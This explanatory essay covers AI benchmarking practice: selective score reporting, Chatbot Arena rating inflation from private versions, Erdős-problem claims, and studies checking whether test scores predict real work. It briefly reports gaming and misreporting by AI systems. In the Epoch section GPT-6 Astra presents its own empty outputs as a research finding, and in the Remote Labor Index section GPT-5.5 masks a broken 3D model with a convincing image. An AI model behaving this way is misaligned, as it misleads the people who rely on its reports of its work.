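Companies probably run many more tests than they mention when they launch a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which ones were mentioned in 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 prominent developers, four Chinese and the rest American or European. The study covers press releases and company blog posts, because those reach the public, and leaves out the longer technical documents. The announcements named 231 different benchmarks.

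Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME (an American school mathematics contest), appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find few scores in common. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different tests, as happened with Anthropic's and Meta's conflicting AutomationBench figures in September 2026.

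These percentages make announcements seem more idiosyncratic than they are, because they count each benchmark once however often companies use it. Nearly three quarters of the announcements named at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A benchmark can also be rare for innocent reasons. The study covered models that generate images, audio and video, which need their own tests. In addition, 28.1% of the benchmarks had come out only that year, so other developers had had little time to adopt them.

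A more serious limitation is that the study records only published scores, and only the developer knows the scores it left out. Suppose two models each have an even chance of beating the other on any benchmark. A developer that runs 20 benchmarks will win about ten and can publish only the wins. Another developer might publish the same scores because those benchmarks are closest to its customers' work. Counting the benchmarks in announcements can't distinguish the two developers.

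Some other findings are harder to explain by customers' needs. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, resistance to manipulation or any other aspect of safety. Companies usually cover those subjects in technical documents, which fewer people read.

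Baack and colleagues also found that criticism of a benchmark did not seem to deter developers from mentioning it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that published research contradicted. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after this review. Almost half the year was still to come, so that share is roughly what one would expect if the review had made no difference.

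They conclude from this evidence that benchmarks now work as "narrative devices", which companies use to tell a story of progress and to position their products. This interpretation has much weaker support than the counts. It rests partly on a close reading of the papers that introduced five popular benchmarks. Two of those papers do give measuring progress towards AGI as a goal. But the people who wrote them mostly don't write launch announcements, and a company may quote a score simply because its rivals quote theirs. A list of the scores that a company considered announcing but dropped would be better evidence of motive.

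### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A company can also choose among several versions of the same model, which is harder to notice because the public usually hears of only one. The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. By 2025, billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

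Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face weaker opponents than others. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports and online games. Each AI model gets a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with rating *R*ₐ beats a model with rating *R*ᵦ with probability

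P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 20 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 52.9%, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 64%. The software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

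Every rating is an estimate that depends partly on chance. After 1,200 votes against opponents of about equal strength, a model's rating has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 10 points. Four times as many votes would halve that error. An error of 10 points hardly changes how often a model wins, but it can change the model's rank, because many models have nearly the same rating.

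### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under invented names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that this was the main way the ranking had become unfair. They sampled contests from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. Meta had 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Including a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images brought Meta's total to 43.

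The site didn't publish the scores of versions that stayed private, so a developer could test many versions, release the one voters liked best and never mention the rest. Singh and colleagues suspect this had been going on for some time. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead the next day. They think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once. This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence is circumstantial.

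In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place, which puzzled people who had tried it and didn't find it that good. The likely reason, mentioned in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a separate version "optimized for conversationality", so the public had a score for a model it couldn't use. Yann LeCun later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

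### How much the best of many versions gains from luck

Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. This bias comes entirely from publishing the highest rating, since every vote is genuine and no single rating is biased on its own.

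| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation after 1,200 votes each | Average inflation after 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from 27 to 50 versions adds very little. Collecting more votes does much more to reduce the inflation.

Real versions differ in quality, which reduces the part of the top-rated version's lead that is due to luck. If the true ratings of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the observed ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points. The top-rated version will then appear about 45 points above the average version. On average, 36 of those points are a real advantage and 9 are luck.

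The dispute that followed centred on this distinction. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 100 points for just 10 versions. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions. In a simple model, the versions' scores would have to have a spread of about 27 points to produce the first gain and about 65 points to produce the second.

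Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its real data and that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes gains from real differences between versions with gains from luck. According to the note, only the gains from luck are an error, because helping a developer find a better version is part of a benchmark's job. In its own simulation of identical versions, based on real votes, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for the same numbers, so Arena's estimate is believable.

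The researchers had also run a live test. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site that the two copies were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that a 17-point gap is unremarkable when the margins of error are roughly 20 points either way. But a developer who saw both scores and published the higher one would still have gained four places by luck. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a 38-point gap, so voters probably did prefer one version.

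Arena also argues, correctly, that the luck disappears over time because visitors keep voting after a model's release. If a rating starts 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, and the site counts old and new votes together, the error falls to about 10 points after another 1,200 votes and to about 2 points after another 10,800. But most news coverage comes at the start. At the time of the dispute, the site announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release. Under the assumptions above, the best of 27 equal versions would then be rated about 16 points too high. Arena said it would label scores from developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

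So luck probably added points to some launch-day scores, but far fewer than 100. A larger concern is that a version can win because visitors prefer its style, and that advantage will last however many votes come in. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the site. Choosing the most popular of 27 versions therefore finds the model that best suits these voters, which may not be the most accurate one. The chatty version of Maverick appears to be an example.

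Testing many versions also gives a developer more visitor requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by another AI model, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting much better in general.

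Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, and they say their frustrating experience with it prompted the study. Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and apply to everyone, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also says its policy stops developers from just reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison found this answer disappointing, because the developer can see all the scores before choosing which model to release. He wants to know how many versions a company tested and how the others scored.

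### Solutions that were already in the literature

Open mathematics problems seem less vulnerable to selective reporting, since a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed before it. But someone has to check that the problem was still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced a set of solutions without checking this.

Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online catalogue that marks each one as open or solved, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called Weil's post a dramatic misrepresentation,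 and Weil deleted it.

Finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician months of work, so GPT-5 had done something useful, but the post misdescribed it. Counting failed attempts would not have corrected the mistake, because none of the ten solutions was new.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that were still open, so anyone who still cites this episode to show that AI can't solve open problems is understating what AI can do. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's prediction of roughly how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points in a plane. By September, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), his problems had become an informal benchmark of AI's mathematical ability.

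### Success rates when someone counts the failures

An informal benchmark has no fixed list of problems and no record of failures. When OpenAI published its ten results on 1 August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown later said there had been such failures, including attempts on the Millennium Problems.

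The announcement leaves out how many problems OpenAI tried, and that number makes a large difference to anyone who wants to use the system. Everything in the announcement is consistent with OpenAI having tried 20 problems to get ten solutions, at a cost of up to $4,000 per solution, or 1,000 problems, at up to $200,000 per solution.

Tao calls the "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. He says companies and individuals have little reason to disclose that a tool made no progress on a problem, and when they do, the news is less likely to spread on social media. Even if they published their failures, most people would therefore still hear mainly about successes. He returned to the subject in his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said that most of the evidence had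 not come from controlled conditions. Tao is criticizing the evidence, not predicting that AI will fail. The essay based on the lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), assumes for the sake of argument that AI will be able to do research-level mathematics and asks what mathematicians should then value.

Epoch AI and Bloom fixed a list of problems before running any models so that they could get a proper success rate. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 in his catalogue that were still open in August 2026. Five AI models each had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. Solving a problem meant proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a proof-checking program. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

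Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and they don't reliably show that GPT-6 Astra was better than the models that scored zero. The test probably also underestimates the success rate on Erdős problems in general, because Bloom chose difficult ones and the budget was small. Some models may have found an argument that they couldn't write out in Lean.

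The result was out of date within weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, including many of the 68 problems on the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. The list is now less useful for testing new models because their training data may include the published solutions.

This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). But the success rate still depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

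| What counts as a success | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on the 68 Erdős problems, summer 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Any result in OpenAI's October 2026 release | 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions in that release | 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results in that release with a complete Lean proof | 4,000 | about 156 | 3.9% |

The rows don't show how much AI improved between the summer and October, because the lists of problems differed. The success rate fell from 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement to 9.3%, but that doesn't mean the model got worse. A success rate depends on which problems are on the list, and a company can raise it by choosing easier ones. The most useful comparison is the number of Bloom's 68 problems that remain unsolved, since that list stayed the same.

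Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total per result was about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. GPT-6 Astra's two Erdős solutions cost about $10,000 each if it used its full budget on every problem. These are low prices for solving problems that had been open for years, and a company confident in its model has little to lose by disclosing the prices.

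An average can also hide how much computing went into the most famous result. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in full the following month. OpenAI said that the October proof had not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed much more computing than the average of three hours. Only ten of the proofs in the release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

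### A count over the most-discussed problems

When a company chooses the problems, readers can wonder whether it chose ones that suited its model. Selecting them by a rule unrelated to AI removes that doubt. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of them researchers and AI systems had resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

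Fewer than 32 resolutions in those 34 years is less than one a year, or fewer than 0.5 in half a year, so the recent rate is more than sixty times higher. No choice of starting date would produce a rate like this from the earlier record, so the increase can't be explained by starting the count just before a lucky run. It also can't be explained by one company's publicity, because the ranking reflects what mathematicians had chosen to write about. A different list gives a similar impression. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had rated as the most important.

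The rule also helps correct a belief that made AI look weaker. Two of the most publicised results of mid-2026 were disproofs. One was the unit distance result, and the other was Alpöge's counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5 in July, to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomials. Someone who had heard only of these could easily think that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though nobody had hidden the other results. But djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

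A ranking by mentions favours old problems with names and problems in large fields whose researchers publish a lot. A problem can also attract many papers because its solution would settle other questions, so one breakthrough may resolve several entries on the list. The 32 resolutions could therefore represent fewer than 32 separate achievements. No list of open problems measures the work of finding good questions and building theories, which is much of what mathematicians do, so resolving a third of the most-discussed problems does not amount to doing a third of mathematics.

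The count also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether AI systems have tried the problems that are still open a thousand times or never. Suppose companies had made 5,000 attempts on problems from the list, and each of the 32 solutions came from a single successful attempt. AI would then have resolved 32 famous problems while failing in more than 99% of its attempts. The count also doesn't show how much people helped or what the computing cost, and it misses any solution that a company has kept private, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence it showed METR.

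The number of failures hardly matters for judging whether AI has changed what mathematicians can prove, because 32 famous problems are no longer open. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend a grant on running an AI model on a particular conjecture needs to know the success rate on similar problems at a stated price. Only tests with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, such as Epoch AI's, provide that.

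## Do test results predict useful work?

Mathematicians can use a correct proof as it stands, but nobody needs the answer to an exam question. Employers and patients want to know whether a model with high scores will also do work they can use. Scores can overstate a model's usefulness because the tasks are easy to grade or because the model was trained for the test. They can also do so because benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These reasons don't show by how much scores overstate usefulness, so several groups have given models real work, or something close to it, and compared the results with test scores.

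### Epoch AI's own jobs

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best AI agents of the time to do his job. They failed every task. In his account for Epoch AI, he called such trials an underrated way to track how AI might affect real jobs, because the usual benchmarks all seemed to run into the same problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October his colleagues had expanded the trial to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

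In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed similarly on both the work and the tests. Each met 65% of the work's requirements on average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that they scored 164 and 166 points, respectively, on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A month later, the index scores and the task results no longer matched. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record. Both companies' newer models therefore scored around eight to ten index points higher than the ones tested in October. If the two rounds of tasks were equally hard, Anthropic's model also improved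 by 17 points on the tasks, while OpenAI's did not improve.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. Epoch AI is also a single small organisation, and its staff were judging models that could take over their own jobs.

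None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though Hong reports that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. These results understate what the models can do, because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

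An average of 65% can also sound better than it is. Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying, so anyone who relied on its report would have been worse off than with no report.

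Models showed similar weaknesses in research in the November round. They reused existing ideas, stopped after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for human review.

### Code that passes its tests

When programmers submit a change to an open-source project, the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned because of faulty and leaked tasks, uses automated tests instead. To see how much difference this makes, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The AI changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025,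 the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

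Without the adjustment, the gap grows to 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. But the 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to 30. METR's own margins of error leave out this uncertainty, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its exact size.

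Some of the rejected code didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Other changes worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. METR found that Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but that many more of the newer model's failures were only matters of code quality. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this progress. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

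METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. OpenAI points out a related problem: in benchmarks of this type, the original requests came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, but a model sees only the written request. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers not to object if a change came without new tests, which favoured the AI.

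In 2025, someone who took a score of 60% to mean "AI can fix 60% of real software problems" was therefore much too optimistic about unsupervised work. METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing, and this evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released. Nobody has shown that the same gap applies to the models of late 2026.

Code that needs more checking also takes up reviewers' time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI programming tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programming benchmark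 doesn't measure this extra work, because it ends when the code passes the tests.

### Freelance projects and office documents

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with paid professionals across many occupations, but their results differ widely. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Other professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the person's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

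The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values the projects at more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

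GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. Different standards can't explain much of it either, since both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

The length of the work probably doesn't explain the gap between the two tests, because models do no worse on the Remote Labor Index's longer projects than on its shorter ones. The index's projects do take longer overall, with a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, while a GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, and they finished in minutes some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours. It is clearly misleading here to project from how long a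 job takes a person to how well a model will do it, so METR's time horizon, which works well for programming, can't summarise performance on this mixture of jobs.

The scores probably differ mainly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and the instructions and attached files supply nearly everything the model needs. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in three-dimensional design, video and sound, where an agent has to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. The mix of tasks largely determines the headline score. Based on its two scores, GPT-5.2 would get 64% on a benchmark made up of nine parts GDPval and one part Remote Labor Index, and 9% if the proportions were reversed.

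Neither mixture is obviously right, since an accountant can learn more from GDPval and an animator from the Remote Labor Index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and finance, where they expect the most expensive models to be worth their price. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but a benchmark of fields that suit AI would give a poor estimate of AI's effect on overall employment.

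It is unclear how much of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models themselves without running an older model under the same conditions. The newer models worked with better software, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, because it costs more to run, and $50 for the others. Chance is a smaller concern, since the 15.8% result (38 of 240 projects) has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

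新智元 reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5 in July, when the model had attempted only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety pointed out at the time that the score would be 14.6% even if the model failed all the remaining projects. This is a good way to report an incomplete test, because readers could see the worst case, and the final score fell between the two figures.

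People still quote the old result. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter gave 2.5% as the best score on the Remote Labor Index, months after the best score had risen sixfold. Epoch AI's own page on the index describes scores as "in the low single-digit percentages". Bowman called this habit underclaiming. The opposite mistake would be to read GDPval's 83% as the share of professional jobs that AI can do, since a job also includes finding out what the client wants and dealing with what goes wrong.

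The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators, who are slow and expensive. It set the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human one, then used it on two newer models:

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
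| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the new ones look two to three times as good as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model along with a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the problem, and current agents are weak at using such software. AI-graded versions of GDPval call for the same caution, because OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

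### Good answers that don't reach the patient

A model that answers well in a test may not help the person using it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with colleagues at the University of Oxford in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

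When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of urgency in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group on both measures.

Of the 60 percentage points lost, about 30 disappeared before the model named a condition and about 30 afterwards. People often left out important symptoms, as real patients do, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Many users then failed to pick the right condition from the several the model had suggested. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and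 the other to lie down in a dark room.

A benchmark that supplies all the symptoms and grades the model's own answer can't measure how often people leave out symptoms or fail to use a correct answer. Bean and colleagues also had an AI play the patient, but those results did not predict how real people would do. So in 2024, when the team ran the trial, a headline saying that a chatbot could diagnose 95% of cases would have greatly overstated its value to the public.

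The trial may understate or overstate how well real patients would do. The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would, but they also had a clear written list of symptoms to work from. All three models are now old, and a newer one could ask for missing symptoms and finish with a single clear recommendation, which would address both losses. The trial therefore can't show that chatbots are useless to patients in December 2026. There is still a strong reason to repeat the experiment with people using newer models, because the old models' excellent scores did not predict the problem.

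### The trial that found a slowdown

The best-known evidence that AI was less useful than people would expect from its test scores came from METR. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

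The slowdown was surprising because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later said that the maintainers' low acceptance rate made it slightly less surprising, since programmers have to find and fix problems that automated tests miss.

People soon shortened the finding to "AI slows down developers". METR (2025) had expected this kind of misreading and suspected that the general claim might not be true. It considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary. The trial supports that summary better because the programmers' beliefs were about 40 percentage points away from the measured result, while the confidence interval for the slowdown only narrowly excluded zero. The trial also covered 16 programmers who knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an AI tool to add.

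METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

The more serious problem was that many more programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Becker and colleagues think these refusals probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

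Suppose that five of ten programmers save 10% of their time with AI and the other five save 40%. The average saving is 25%, but if four of the programmers who save 40% refuse to work without AI, the average among the remaining six is 15%. Some programmers reported very large savings to METR, but the first trial had shown that such reports are unreliable.

People then misreported the follow-up in the opposite direction. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), they posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. They had used the more favourable of two estimates and left out both its uncertainty and METR's warning that the data were unreliable. They also mistook an 18% reduction in time per task for an 18% increase in productivity, when it means finishing 22% more tasks per hour.

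So the first headline was too pessimistic as a general statement about AI, increasingly so as the tools improved. The second was more definite than the data justified, though the true speed-up may have been larger than 18%.

### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

In August 2025 Fortune and many other outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

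The report does say that 95% of organisations were getting no return. But its own breakdown separates general chatbots from tools built for a particular business task, and the 5% success rate applies only to the second group:

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Tools for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into successful use | 40% | 5% |

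The 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never piloted such a tool. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75%. For general chatbots, the failure rate was 20%, assuming every organisation that adopted one had piloted it first.

The report also counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day could easily fall short. The sample was small too. If the percentages came from the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% would be two or three of them. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, since the report recommended AI agents that learn from feedback and remember past work, which is close to what the project develops.

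The headline was therefore too pessimistic about pilots, and it was a poor guide to what the models could do. Companies can fail to profit from a capable model because it doesn't fit their way of working, and the report attributed the failures more to this than to the quality of the models. It also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, often without official approval. This doesn't show that the companies benefited, since the programmers in METR's trial also liked tools that were slowing them down. It is fair to conclude that few companies could point to a measurable return from specialised AI tools in the first half of 2025.

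Critics of AI repeated the 95% figure for much the same reason that companies repeat record scores. It was striking, simple and apparently backed by a famous university. Negative results are also selected before they reach the public, so a reader who discounts only the positive ones will underestimate AI.

### A study that would settle the question

Most of this research tests a few models on one kind of work. To find out how well test scores predict how well a model does a job, researchers would need to see whether work improves as scores rise across many models.

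Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict useful work by starting with one occupation, such as bookkeeping, and drawing tasks at random from its records, so that nobody chooses tasks because AI does them well or badly. They would then randomly assign workers to models with widely different benchmark scores, including some models with the same score. Reviewers who didn't know which model each worker had used would decide when the work was acceptable. The main measures would be the total time until acceptance, including corrections and reviewers' time, and any serious errors found later. Each model should also do some of the tasks alone, because a model that helps workers can still do the job poorly without them.

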